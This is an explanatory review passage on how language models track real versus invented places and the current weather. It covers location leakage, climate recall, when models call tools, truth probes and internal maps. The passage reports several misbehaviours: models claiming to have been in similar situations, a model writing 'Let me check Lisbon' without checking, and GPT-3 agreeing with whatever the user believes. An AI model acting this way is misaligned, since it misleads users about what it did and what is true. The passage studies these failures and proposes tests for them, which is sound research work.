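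Models also differ in whether they claim personal experience. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, prompted three smaller models to reply as peers to people caring for relatives with dementia. Llama-3.1-8B claimed to have "been in similar situations", while GPT-4o-mini typically wrote that many caregivers share such feelings, which offers much of the same comfort without inventing a relative. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the text in real caregivers' replies, 1.7% in Llama's and 0.2% in GPT-4o-mini's. These percentages don't measure how often the models invented experiences, because phrases like "I'm sorry to hear that" also count towards them.

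### A location in the user's profile

When an operator adds the user's location to the context, the model can use it to find a nearby pharmacy, but it may also mention the place when nobody asked about it. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, call this "location leakage". They paired each of 100 open-ended requests unrelated to geography with each of 193 countries, for a total of 19,300 combinations. In one example, a model whose context placed the user in Kiribati began a metaphor about time with "Time is a tide in Kiribati".

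For each combination, the measure compares two probabilities:

λ₀ = P(reply names the country | no location in the context)

λ꜀ = P(reply names the country | that country in the context).

Col and Chan supplied the country in a short profile block above the user's message, in the system prompt, or in both. Without a location, no model named the country in more than 0.04% of replies. The table gives the percentages when a location was supplied.

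| Model | System prompt | Profile block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |

Col and Chan describe the largest effect, Llama's 31.7%, as 793 times the baseline. That multiple depends on rounding and on only eight baseline replies. The raw counts, 6,121 replies against 8, give about 765. The difference between the percentages, nearly a third of Llama's replies, is a more reliable measure. Llama's figure for the profile block alone is less certain, because Col and Chan give it as 22.3% but report 1,714 such replies, which would be 8.9% of 19,300.

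Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the country about four times as often when the location appeared next to the user's message as when it appeared in the system prompt. Supplying the location in both places didn't always increase leakage. The combined figure for GPT-5-nano comes from only 5,363 replies.

A program detected leakage by searching the first 500 characters of each reply for the country's name or any word in that name longer than three letters. This search would miss a reply that mentioned only Bishkek when the profile named Kyrgyzstan, so the true rates may be higher. A word such as "United" or "South" could also produce a false match, though the near-zero baseline suggests this was rare. The wording of the system prompt may have raised the rates, since it included the instruction to "avoid being generic", which is easy to follow by adding a local detail.

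In another version of the experiment, the profile gave the location as "Unknown", and that word appeared in 0.48% to 2.86% of Llama's replies. Some replies clearly used it as a place name, as in "Unknown locals". Col and Chan conclude that the profile's format can affect a reply even without a real location. But "unknown" is also an ordinary English word, and their baseline counted names of countries, so the baseline doesn't show how often "unknown" would have appeared anyway.

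λ꜀ − λ₀ has the same form as the sensitivity score for weather, so it measures how much the replies depend on the context. Llama's score of about 0.32 means its replies often followed the profile. A high score would be good for a question about pharmacies, but for a metaphor about time it means the model used information that the request didn't call for. The metaphor isn't false, however, and the experiment didn't count claims such as "I live in Kiribati too". It shows how a model could use a supplied place to invent a home, but not how often that happens.

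Col and Chan also tried to remove the habit by training Llama and Qwen to give the same neutral answer whatever the country. Llama's leakage went from 13.74% to 13.56% and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88%, changes small enough to be chance. Col and Chan infer that pre-training embedded the habit deeply in the weights. But they tried only one light form of further training, which is too little evidence for that conclusion, because a different method might succeed. It would be easier to try directly instructing the models to use the location only when the question depends on it.

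### What models remember about the climate

Without a weather report, a model can still estimate the weather from what it learned about a place in training. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* by asking models for the average July air temperature between 1991 and 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart. The prompt gave the coordinates and, where available, the nearest city, region and country. They tested 17 model configurations without tools and averaged ten answers from each one for every point.

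They compared the averages with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical weather model. Their main measure was the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between the model's and ERA5's temperatures. Squaring makes large misses count heavily. GPT-5 had the lowest error, 3.49°C, and most configurations fell between 3 and 6°C. The worst result, 10.20°C, came from a model its developers had trained specially on climate texts.

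Mountains account for much of the error. The following figures are for GPT-5, and a positive bias means its answers were too warm on average.

| Height above sea level | Share of land points | Error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 m | 60.5% | 1.93°C | −0.14°C |
| 500–1,000 m | 19.2% | 2.30°C | +0.61°C |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.11°C | +1.50°C |
| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.9% | 5.23°C | +3.76°C |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 1.4% | 11.66°C | +10.64°C |

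Weighting each height band's squared error by its share of the points shows that places above 1,500 metres, about a tenth of the total, produce about two-thirds of GPT-5's squared error. Below that height, its error is about 2.2°C, so the global figure of 3.49°C probably overstates GPT-5's error for a low-lying city such as Lisbon.

Many of the models made smaller errors when they were given place names. When Kuznetsov and colleagues left out the city, region and country, errors rose by 27% on average. GPT-5-mini's error rose from 3.68 to 5.57°C, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. A name may give a model better access to what it has learned because people writing about a town's summers use its name far more often than its coordinates.

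The models did poorly on changes over time. When asked how much July temperatures had risen between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024, GPT-5 gave an average of 0.96°C across the land points, close to the ERA5 figure of 1.05°C. But its estimates for individual points had almost no correlation with the actual warming there. A model can learn the overall rise from general articles about climate change, but few texts describe the trend at a particular point.

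Even perfect knowledge of July averages would not tell a model what the weather is today. A 30-year July average combines 930 days and nights into one number, and a heatwave this afternoon doesn't change it. Let T be today's temperature, m the true average for the place and a the model's remembered average. Over many July days, the average squared error is

E[(a − T)²] = (a − m)² + Var(T),

where Var(T) measures how much individual days vary around the average. If the remembered average is wrong by 2°C and the days have a standard deviation of 3°C, the typical error is √(4 + 9), or about 3.6°C. Correcting the average completely would only reduce it to 3°C, because the model would still give the same answer on hot and cool days. Those two numbers are invented, but no improvement in remembered climate removes the second term. A temperature doesn't settle whether it is sunny, either.

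A user who asks for the current temperature may assume the answer is a measurement. A model with only an average to go on can harmlessly say "Lisbon averages about 23°C in July", but it would be misleading to say "It's 23°C in Lisbon right now".

### Calling a tool, asking or declining

To do better than the climate average, a model has to recognise that it needs live data and request it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a test with tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented event that no training text could describe, so the model has to use a tool to answer. The six models tested come from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, and all are well behind the strongest current systems.

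By default, the models called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. An unnecessary call wastes a little time and money, which is a minor problem for someone asking about the weather. A prompt that described tools as expensive and asked for sparing use did more harm, because the models also skipped calls they needed. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones for each reduction of one call per task. The milder instruction to call tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing.

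Sun and colleagues also told models to reason, before acting, about whether they needed a tool. This helped some models on easy tasks, but the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid request. A weather chatbot with this fault could write "Let me check Lisbon" and then give a forecast without checking. A user can't tell whether the chatbot checked unless the app displays the request.

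The models' internal activations contained better information about when a tool was needed than their behaviour suggested. Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to predict which tasks a model would fail without a tool. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.89 and 0.96. They then started the model's reply with a sentence based on this prediction, such as "I need to use a tool for this question". This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The title of their paper describes this as models already knowing when to call tools, but a probe can read information that the model itself doesn't use.

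Models may be worse at judging whether they need a tool for a question about the weather than for one about When2Tool's invented events. An unfamiliar name is a clue that the answer isn't in the model's weights, but "Lisbon" and "July" are familiar and readily suggest "sunny", so a model could do well on invented events and still fail to check the weather.

*RealControlBench* (2026) tests whether a model recognizes when not to call a tool. Of its 3,109 requests, 1,226 call for a tool, 873 lack necessary information and 1,010 can't be answered with any available tool. If information is missing, such as the town in a request for the weather, the model should ask for it. If no suitable tool exists, the model shouldn't call one. A scripted continuation then supplies the missing tool to check that the model will use it and hasn't simply learned to decline.

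*AgentAbstain* (2026) takes a related approach, using 263 pairs of tasks in which the model should act in one version and hold back in the other. A model that always refused would get every hold-back version right, so the main score takes both versions into account. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the model has started using its tools, for example when a tool fails. Similarly, if a weather lookup returns an error, the model knows the city and has made the correct request but still doesn't know whether it is raining, and "sunny" is still a likely continuation.

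A model may call the right tool and still give a reply that doesn't match the result. When2Tool's accuracy scores give some evidence of whether replies follow tool results, because a model usually can't solve a hard task without using what the tool returns. But when a task is about an invented event, the model has no familiar answer to give instead. A test of a weather assistant should therefore include a result that conflicts with the familiar answer, such as heavy rain in July.

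### A test that a reader could run

Anyone with a developer account for a chat model can run such a test, because their own code can return whatever tool results the test requires. The system prompt should give a fixed date, 14 July, and describe a friendly travel assistant. The six conditions below are based partly on *RealControlBench* and *AgentAbstain*.

| Condition | What the model gets | A good reply |
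|---|---|---|
| Dry report | City and a tool that returns "clear sky, 29°C" | It's sunny |
| Wet report | City and a tool that returns "heavy rain, 19°C" | It's raining |
| Failed lookup | City and a tool that returns an error | The lookup failed |
| No city | A working tool but no city | A question about which city |
| No tool | City only | It can't check, though July is usually dry |
| Late tool | City only, then a tool with the wet report in the next turn | An admission first, then a call and a report of rain |

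Chen's early null result shows the danger of relying on one kind of message. The experiment should therefore use twenty wordings, some direct ("Is it sunny in Lisbon right now?") and some sociable ("My sister has just landed in Lisbon. What's it like out there?"). None should hint at what the weather is. With five fresh conversations per wording, there are 100 conversations per condition and 600 in total. The condition without a city should use the same messages with "Lisbon" left out.

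Before starting, the reader should decide what counts as writing "sunny". "It's a lovely bright day there" counts, but "Lisbon is usually sunny in July" doesn't. Someone who doesn't know which condition each reply came from should score the final replies, with the tool results removed. The reader can check separately in the software's log whether the model made a valid request.

If the model writes "sunny" in 98 of 100 conversations with the dry report and 20 of 100 with the wet one, its sensitivity score is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. If all the conversations were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

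1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.08.

But five conversations with the same wording are likely to resemble each other, so the true margin may be wider. A safer method is to score each wording separately and base the margin on how much the twenty scores vary. If their standard deviation is 0.20, the margin is about 0.09.

The other conditions can be measured with simple counts. Without a tool, there is no report to swap, so a reader can count how often the model states the current weather as a fact. After a failed lookup, the same count shows whether the model infers the weather from the climate without mentioning the error.

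Another 100 conversations can test whether the model invents surroundings. In each, the user describes an afternoon walk and asks how the assistant's afternoon is going, and the reader counts claims to be in a place or to see some weather. Repeating the set with an instruction that the assistant has no past or surroundings, and again with an unrelated rule, would extend Chen's controls to claims about the present. If no inventions appear in 100 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, because a model with that rate would produce none in 100 conversations about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 3,000 conversations with no inventions.

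Someone without a developer account can test a finished chatbot by choosing 50 cities and asking about the weather in each on one wet day and one dry day in the same month, in a new chat each time. The tester then compares the replies with records from an independent weather station. This takes longer, but it tests every step between the actual weather and the reply, including any lookup, which can return yesterday's report.

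## Tests of whether models keep real and invented places apart

The same language model may give a tourist directions in Lisbon and help a child write a story set in Bikini Bottom, the undersea city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Doing both well requires facts about each place and some way to track which one is real. Researchers have looked for this distinction in models' answers, in the probabilities models assign to statements and in their internal activations.

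### A supplied text against stored facts

The paragraph that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome comes from Fakepedia, a collection that Monea and colleagues made in 2023. They started with facts that GPT2-XL, an older model, could complete correctly, and changed one part of each to produce 21,308 false claims. A language model then wrote paragraphs based on such claims.

Someone writing a story set in that altered Europe needs a model that answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is in the story and "Paris" when asked where it is in reality. The difference between a model's results with and without the instruction to rely only on the paragraph roughly measures how well it switches between the text and the real world.

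| Model | Chose the false claim, with instruction | Without instruction | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 90% | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 1% | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| Llama 2 70B | 90% | 73% | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 1% | 27 |

None of these models switched well. Mistral 7B followed the paragraph almost regardless of the instruction, while GPT-4 Turbo mostly kept to the facts it had learned. The ideal gap is 100 points only if every question without the instruction is about the real world, but a question that comes straight after a paragraph may well be about the paragraph.

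The format also allowed only one answer, so a model couldn't give the most helpful reply, which is that the text puts the tower in Rome but the real one is in Paris.

In a harder version, the paragraph implied the false claim in two steps. For example, it might place the tower next to a museum and the museum in Rome. GPT-4 Turbo chose the false claim in 50% of cases with the instruction and 5% without it. This 45-point gap may not reflect better switching, because there were only two options and Monea and colleagues think the 50% may come from guessing.

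They also examined the internal computation of two smaller models, Llama 2 7B and GPT2-XL, and from that alone could predict with 92.8% accuracy whether an answer would follow the paragraph. Copying from a text and recalling a fact therefore seem to involve different processes in these models. But this doesn't show that either model detected that the paragraph was false.

### A steady account of what is true

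Fiction usually changes some facts and keeps the rest. The Harry Potter books, for example, add magic to a world that still has schools and friendship. In *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) reason that a model can write such fiction reliably only if it has a stable set of facts to change, whether or not those facts are correct.

To look for one, they tested nine models, all from 2023 or earlier, on 885 statements, including facts, conspiracy theories, stereotypes and fiction. They asked about each statement in five ways. Two of the questions were "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" In another, the user claimed to believe the statement and asked whether that was right. In a further version, the user claimed to believe the statement was false, so a consistent model would have to give the opposite answer.

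Small changes in wording often changed a model's answer. Mistral 7B agreed that Canadian butter had a different consistency in 2021, then denied it when the user claimed to believe it. GPT-3 tended to agree with whatever the user believed, so it endorsed contradictory claims. Khatun and Brown found that only two models, GPT-4 Turbo and the small open model zephyr-7b-alpha, gave fairly stable answers about what is true. They read the replies by hand and described the main trends without giving rates, so it isn't clear how large the differences between models were.

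For statements about fiction, a change of answer can be correct. "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" can be true in a quiz and false of the real world. A model that answered "yes" to "Is this true?" and "no" to the question about the real world would look inconsistent in this test, although it had correctly distinguished fiction from reality. Such cases probably explain little of the overall result, because the inconsistencies were most common for controversies and misconceptions.

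Khatun and Brown then asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement was true. The stories based on fictional statements all had the same plot. For example, nobody believes in unicorns until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one. None of the stories took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals. Khatun and Brown see the repeated plot as a sign that the models lack a view of the world that an author could alter.

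But the unicorn plot could also suggest that models do distinguish real animals from invented ones. The story begins with everyone doubting unicorns, as in the real world, and then explains how that changed. If a model didn't distinguish between real and invented animals, its story wouldn't need the discovery. The stories may show a lack of imagination more than confusion about what exists.

### The same statement after two introductions

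A model's verdict can depend on how the user phrases the question and on how developers trained the model to reply. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, study a method that doesn't ask for a verdict. They place the same statement after two introductions, "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:", and compare how probable the model makes its words in each case. For a statement y of L tokens, the score is

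E(y) = [log P(y | "true" introduction) − log P(y | "false" introduction)] / L.

They average this over five pairs of introductions with different wordings. A positive score means that the statement fits better after the "true" introduction.

Suppose the average log probability per token of "Lisbon is in Portugal" is −1.2 after the "true" introduction and −1.5 after the "false" one. The score is the difference, 0.3. "Székesfehérvár is in Hungary" contains a much rarer name, so its figures might be −3.2 and −3.5, but its score is also 0.3. The rare name lowers both figures by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other removes its effect. When true and false statements are equally common, Srey and colleagues convert a score E into a probability of truth with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᴱ), which gives 57% for both examples.

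The study tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. It measured how often a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.78 in English but only 0.58 in Hindi. Across all eight languages it was 0.69, about the same as for a method that compares the probabilities a model gives to "True" and "False" when offered both as options.

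Cities were one of the six topics. Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, scored 0.87 on German statements about cities and 0.63 on the same statements in Hindi. A poor result in one language therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the facts, which could matter to a traveller who asks about Lisbon in Hindi.

Srey and colleagues didn't test fictional statements, and their two introductions cover only true and false ones. A researcher could add "The following statement is about an invented place:" as a third. For example, the average log probability of "Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean" might be −2.0 after the "true" introduction, −2.1 after the "false" one and −1.2 after the new one. With only the first two, the statement would have a 52% chance of being true, which would suggest that the model is unsure about geography. With all three, and equal starting odds, the figures would be 24% for true,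 22% for false and 54% for invented. The model may therefore have information about the cartoon that the original comparison couldn't detect.

### Reading truth from activations

Researchers can also use probes, which predicted the need for a tool in the experiments on tool use, to look for signs of truth in a model's activations. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes at many points as it processes a statement. If a probe can use these numbers to sort new statements into true and false, the numbers carry information related to truth.

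Marks and Tegmark (2023) popularized the simplest version of this idea in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave models from the LLaMA-2 family statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", along with statements about Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. When they plotted the activations of the larger models, the true statements in each set formed one cluster and the false ones another.

One of their probes uses only the averages of the two clusters. If μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, the "truth direction" is

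θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

If each activation had two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones, θ would be (2, −1). A new statement with the activation (2.5, 1) would score 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The point halfway between the averages would score 2.5, so the probe would classify the statement as true. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

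Such a probe might detect likely wording rather than truth, because "Paris is in France" is both true and common. Marks and Tegmark checked this with negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, even though it makes the sentence false. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of negated statements. By contrast, in the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

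Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses this information. They took the direction they had found from statements about cities and their negations, added it to the activations for false statements about Spanish words, and asked the model to label the statements true or false. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements, to make the model label them false, gave 0.97.

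This is good evidence that something close to truth affects these models' verdicts. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from related features such as "commonly believed". These features can differ for statements about fiction. Millions of viewers would agree that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific, so a probe for common belief might accept the statement while a probe for truth rejected it.

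### How P-StaT treats invented cities

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) added invented places to tests of this kind. Their framework, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), measures whether a model or probe still accepts true statements once researchers treat some invented ones as true. They applied it to 21 open models with 3 to 73 billion parameters, the latest from March 2025. One of their three subjects was the location of cities.

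| Kind of statement | Example | Number, including negations |
|---|---|---|
| True | "The city of Surat is located in India" | 2,768 |
| False | "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic" | 2,732 |
| Fictional | "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" | 700 |
| Synthetic | "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" | 2,712 |

The fictional cities come from lists of places in books, films, games and other media, so many of them probably appeared in the models' training data. A program made up new names for the synthetic statements, and database checks and web searches helped remove any that already existed. Some of these names imitate the letter patterns in the true and false statements, and others imitate those in the fictional ones. This makes it less likely that spelling alone explains a difference between fictional and synthetic statements.

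Dies and colleagues also checked how familiar the names were to each model. Llama-3.3-70B gave the key words an average probability of 0.248 in true statements, 0.182 in fictional ones and 0.021 in synthetic ones. By this measure, fictional cities are much closer to real cities than to newly made-up ones.

In the prompting version, Dies and colleagues first asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. They then put 100 invented statements before the same question, as though these belonged to what the model accepted, and asked again. Their main measure is the retraction rate:

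retraction rate = true statements accepted before but not after / true statements accepted before.

Suppose a model first accepts 160 of 200 true statements about cities. After reading the invented statements, it still accepts 120 of those 160, and it also accepts 4 of the 40 it had rejected. The retraction rate is 40 / 160, or 25%. Dies and colleagues call the new acceptances "expansions", and the expansion rate here is 4 / 40, or 10%. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 62%.

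In the probing version, the researchers train one probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabel a group of invented statements as true, train a second probe and check which of the original true statements it no longer classifies as true. The language model doesn't change, so its activations for "Surat is in India" are the same both times. A retraction here means that the probe's boundary has moved, whereas in the prompting version it means that the model has given a different answer.

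### What unsettled the true statements about cities

For cities, the two versions of P-StaT give opposite results. In the table, the prompting figures are medians across the 21 models. The probe figures combine all the models, and the percentages are shares of the true statements that each probe accepted at first.

| Statements treated as true | Prompting | Main probe | Difference-of-averages probe |
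|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, patterned on true and false statements | 51% | 97 (0.8%) | 932 (8.8%) |
| Synthetic, patterned on fiction | 53% | 112 (0.9%) | 849 (8.0%) |
| Fictional | 27% | 271 (2.2%) | 630 (6.0%) |
| Fictional, only those true in their stories | 17% | 217 (1.8%) | 164 (1.6%) |

In the prompting test, after being given statements about unfamiliar cities such as Norminsk, a typical model no longer accepted about half the true statements it had accepted before. Familiar fictional cities had a much smaller effect, especially when every statement was true within its own story. Dies and colleagues found much the same ranking of effects with 20 or 50 invented statements instead of 100. One explanation is that a model can recognise Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon and keep its answers about other places unchanged, but cannot link Norminsk to a familiar story.

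Another possible explanation is that the nonsense made the models cautious. Dies and colleagues count both "false" and "neither" as a retraction. After 100 statements about unfamiliar, invented places, a model might answer "neither" to everything because the exercise looks like a word game, without having concluded that Surat is outside India. Counting the two answers separately would show how often the models denied a fact.

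The main probe, which has separate directions for true, false and neither, showed the opposite order. It retracted more true statements when the fictional cities were added to the "true" group than when the synthetic ones were. The effects were small, though. As a control, Dies and colleagues also added random numbers that resembled activations but had no meaning. These caused 241 retractions, about as many as the fictional statements did, so the fictional cities' effect on this probe may have little to do with fiction.

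The retraction rate leaves out expansions, the true statements that a probe newly accepts. With the first set of synthetic statements treated as true, the main probe dropped 97 true statements but accepted 461 that it had missed before, a net gain of 364. With the fictional statements, it dropped 271 and gained 296, a net gain of only 25. Treating the nonsensical synthetic statements as true seems to have made this probe more likely to accept true statements.

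The last column comes from the probe that Marks and Tegmark built from the difference between two averages. As in the prompting test, both sets of synthetic statements caused more retractions than the fictional ones, but random numbers made this probe retract 40% of the true statements it had accepted. Adding points to the "true" set shifts its average, which changes the probe's direction. Dies and colleagues therefore consider it less suitable for this purpose.

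The paper's general conclusion is that unfamiliar inventions disrupt models more than familiar fiction does. For cities, the models' answers to prompts support this conclusion well, but the results of the main probe don't.

They also looked for patterns among the statements the models or probes dropped, using Claude Sonnet 4 to suggest labels for groups of similar ones. The dropped statements often involved ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio, which shares its name with the capital of Peru, or little-known places, such as Reggane in Algeria. A model may therefore withdraw a true statement about a small town for reasons similar to those behind its uncertainty about Norminsk.

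### Whether Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean

Dies and colleagues label "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" as neither true nor false in the real world, because the city doesn't exist. This approach makes sense for medical claims, since a chatbot that counted a claim as true because a story supports it might recommend a fictional drug.

But "false" would also be a reasonable answer. Many philosophers would say that the statement is false because it claims there is a city called Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and there isn't. Others hold that a sentence about something that doesn't exist makes no claim. A fan of the cartoon would answer "true", meaning true in the story. A model's choice between the three options may depend more on how it interprets the question than on whether it takes the city to be real.

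This ambiguity doesn't affect the retraction rate directly, because Dies and colleagues calculate that rate only from true statements about real places. The ambiguity would matter if someone used the same labels to grade a model's knowledge of fiction. A better test would include two questions, such as "Where does SpongeBob live?" and "Could a diver visit Bikini Bottom?" A model that answered both correctly would have distinguished the cartoon's setting from the real ocean, regardless of the truth values it assigned.

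The statement also links an invented place to a real one, whereas Norminsk and Jamoates are both invented. Another fictional statement places Quahog, the town in the cartoon *Family Guy*, in Rhode Island. So the fictional and synthetic lists may differ in how much real geography they contain, as well as in how familiar their names are. A prompt that mentions the Pacific and Rhode Island could signal to a model that the questions are about the real world, and this alone might make it withdraw fewer true statements.

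Researchers could separate these influences by building four lists. The examples below include Minas Tirith and Gondor, a city and a kingdom in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*.

| | Real location | Invented location |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar invented city | Bikini Bottom, in the Pacific Ocean | Minas Tirith, in Gondor |
| Unfamiliar invented city | Norminsk, in India | Norminsk, in Jamoates |

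If familiarity protects a model's true answers, both lists in the top row should cause few retractions. If mentioning real places protects them, both lists in the left-hand column should cause few. But the left-hand column might instead cause more retractions, because a model that accepts that Norminsk is in India has added a false city to a real country, and might become less sure about Surat.

### Maps inside the model

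Experiments on internal maps use a probe to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations when it reads the place's name. Plotting the predictions for many cities produces a map. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark presented such maps in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) and argued that models learn "literal world models", not just superficial statistics.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted their results but rejected this conclusion. Dallas and Austin often appear in sentences about Texas, so a program that records which words occur together can place them near each other without having anything a person would call a map. He pointed out that researchers had used much simpler methods to recover rough geography from text in 2009 and 2017. He also objected that the new map put dozens of cities in the middle of the Atlantic.

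The probe may partly explain those misplaced cities. When a name could refer to either of two places and the probe's input doesn't show which, a probe trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting a point between them. Birmingham in England is at about 2°W and Birmingham in Alabama at about 87°W. If both seem equally likely, the best single guess is about 44°W, in the Atlantic. The model might still distinguish the two cities when the rest of a sentence makes clear which one is meant.

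Ernest Davis, who has written a book with Marcus, suggested a way to test whether a model uses its map. A researcher would choose a city that the probe puts in the ocean and ask the model how far it is from a correctly placed city. If the model works out distances from the map, its answer should contain the same error. Davis was confident that it wouldn't, but he hadn't run the test. Using Marks and Tegmark's method of changing activations, a researcher could run a stronger version by moving a city's internal position east and checking whether the distances the model gives change to match.

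Davis also noticed that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, although the two ends meet. Suva in Fiji, at about 178°E, and Apia in Samoa, at about 172°W, are only about 10 degrees apart across the Pacific, but on a straight line they are about 350 degrees apart.

Researchers can also draw a map from a model's answers, without looking at its activations. In 2025, an experimenter gave many language models one pair of coordinates at a time, asked whether the point was on land or water, and shaded each point by the probability the model gave to "land". With points two degrees apart, a map takes about 16,000 questions. The smallest model answered "land" everywhere. Somewhat larger ones produced rounded shapes roughly where the continents should be, and some of the largest drew recognisable coastlines.

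The rounded shapes suggest that the models had learned more than a list of coordinates for individual towns, which would have produced scattered dots. The maps also partly answer the objection that a model may not use the geography a probe finds, because here the geography affects the answers. They don't show how well a model could use it for other tasks. They may also underestimate what a model knows, since many people who can sketch Africa from memory couldn't say whether 14°N, 17°W is on land.

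### Accurate routes on an impossible map

A model can give good directions without a coherent map. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes experiments by Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and colleagues on models that predict routes through New York City. The models gave turn-by-turn directions with almost perfect accuracy. But when the researchers reconstructed street maps from those directions, they found hundreds of streets that don't exist, some with impossible orientations and some passing over other streets.

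The researchers checked in two ways whether a model's map was coherent. The first check uses different routes to the same junction. A driver who goes north and then east may arrive at the same corner as one who goes east and then north, and from there both have the same choice of turns, so a model with a coherent map should offer the same continuations after both routes. The second check uses routes that end at different junctions, where the possible continuations differ and the model's should too. None of the models did well on these checks for New York, though one did for the board game Othello.

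The faults in the map made little difference until the researchers closed 1% of the streets, which cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. On ordinary routes, a model can rely on sequences of turns like those in its training data. A closure forces it to use less familiar sequences, and it may then choose a detour along a street that exists only in its map.

These models learned from routes, not ordinary text, so the figures don't apply directly to chatbots, but they show how a model can mix real and invented places within a single city. Such a model's directions present a nonexistent street the same way they present Broadway. If Sofia, the Lisbon host, had a map like this, she could direct guests to the castle correctly for months and then send one down an imaginary lane on the day of a street festival.

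To find such faults, a tester should close some roads, because a model asked only for common routes would get a nearly perfect score. A test of a weather assistant should likewise include rain in July.

### A good map of a place that doesn't exist

Even a complete and coherent map wouldn't show that a model distinguishes real places from invented ones, because invented places can have good maps too. Suppose a novel mentions that the town of Arrel is three days' walk north of Bostow, and that Cindry is four days' walk east of Bostow. A reader can draw the triangle and work out that the direct route from Arrel to Cindry would take five days:

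√(3² + 4²) = 5.

The novel never mentions the five days. A model that gave this answer would have met Davis's requirement for a real map, by combining separate sentences into a layout and using it to answer a new question, even though none of the three towns exists.

With enough invented towns, a researcher could train a probe to recover their coordinates. It might work better than a probe for real cities, since a careful author can keep an invented map simple and consistent. Readers can follow Tolkien's characters across Gondor as they would follow a guidebook across Portugal, because the text relates each place to its neighbours. Success with either probe would show that the model had learned spatial relations from text, but not that it distinguished real places from invented ones.

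Marcus doubts that a model could read a map from an online fantasy-world generator and work out whether someone travelling from the Kingdom of Lendokia to the Herheimian Empire must pass through the Yeorian Trade Company. This would be a fair test of map reading, and a model that passed it would have a usable map of a place that doesn't exist.

To keep Lisbon apart from Tolkien's Minas Tirith, a model needs information about whether each city is real as well as where it is. Training text provides plenty of clues. Lisbon appears in train timetables, election results and news reports, while the texts about Minas Tirith are mostly novels, reviews and fan discussions. A researcher could train a probe to separate real cities from fictional ones, then test it on cities from books that weren't used to train the probe.

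If the real cities in this test are mostly famous and the invented ones mostly obscure, the probe may learn only how often a name appears in text. It would then classify Reggane as invented and Minas Tirith as real. The test should therefore include both well-known and little-known places among the real cities and among the invented ones.

The same four kinds of place would make a simple test for a finished chatbot. A user could ask how to travel next week to Lisbon, Reggane, Minas Tirith and Norminsk. For the first two, the chatbot should give directions or look them up. For Minas Tirith, it should explain that the city exists only in Tolkien's stories, though it could describe the road there if the user was writing a story. Norminsk has no story behind it, so the best reply is to say that it can't find a place with that name and ask where the user came across it.

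## What training on invented documents does to a model's sense of what is real

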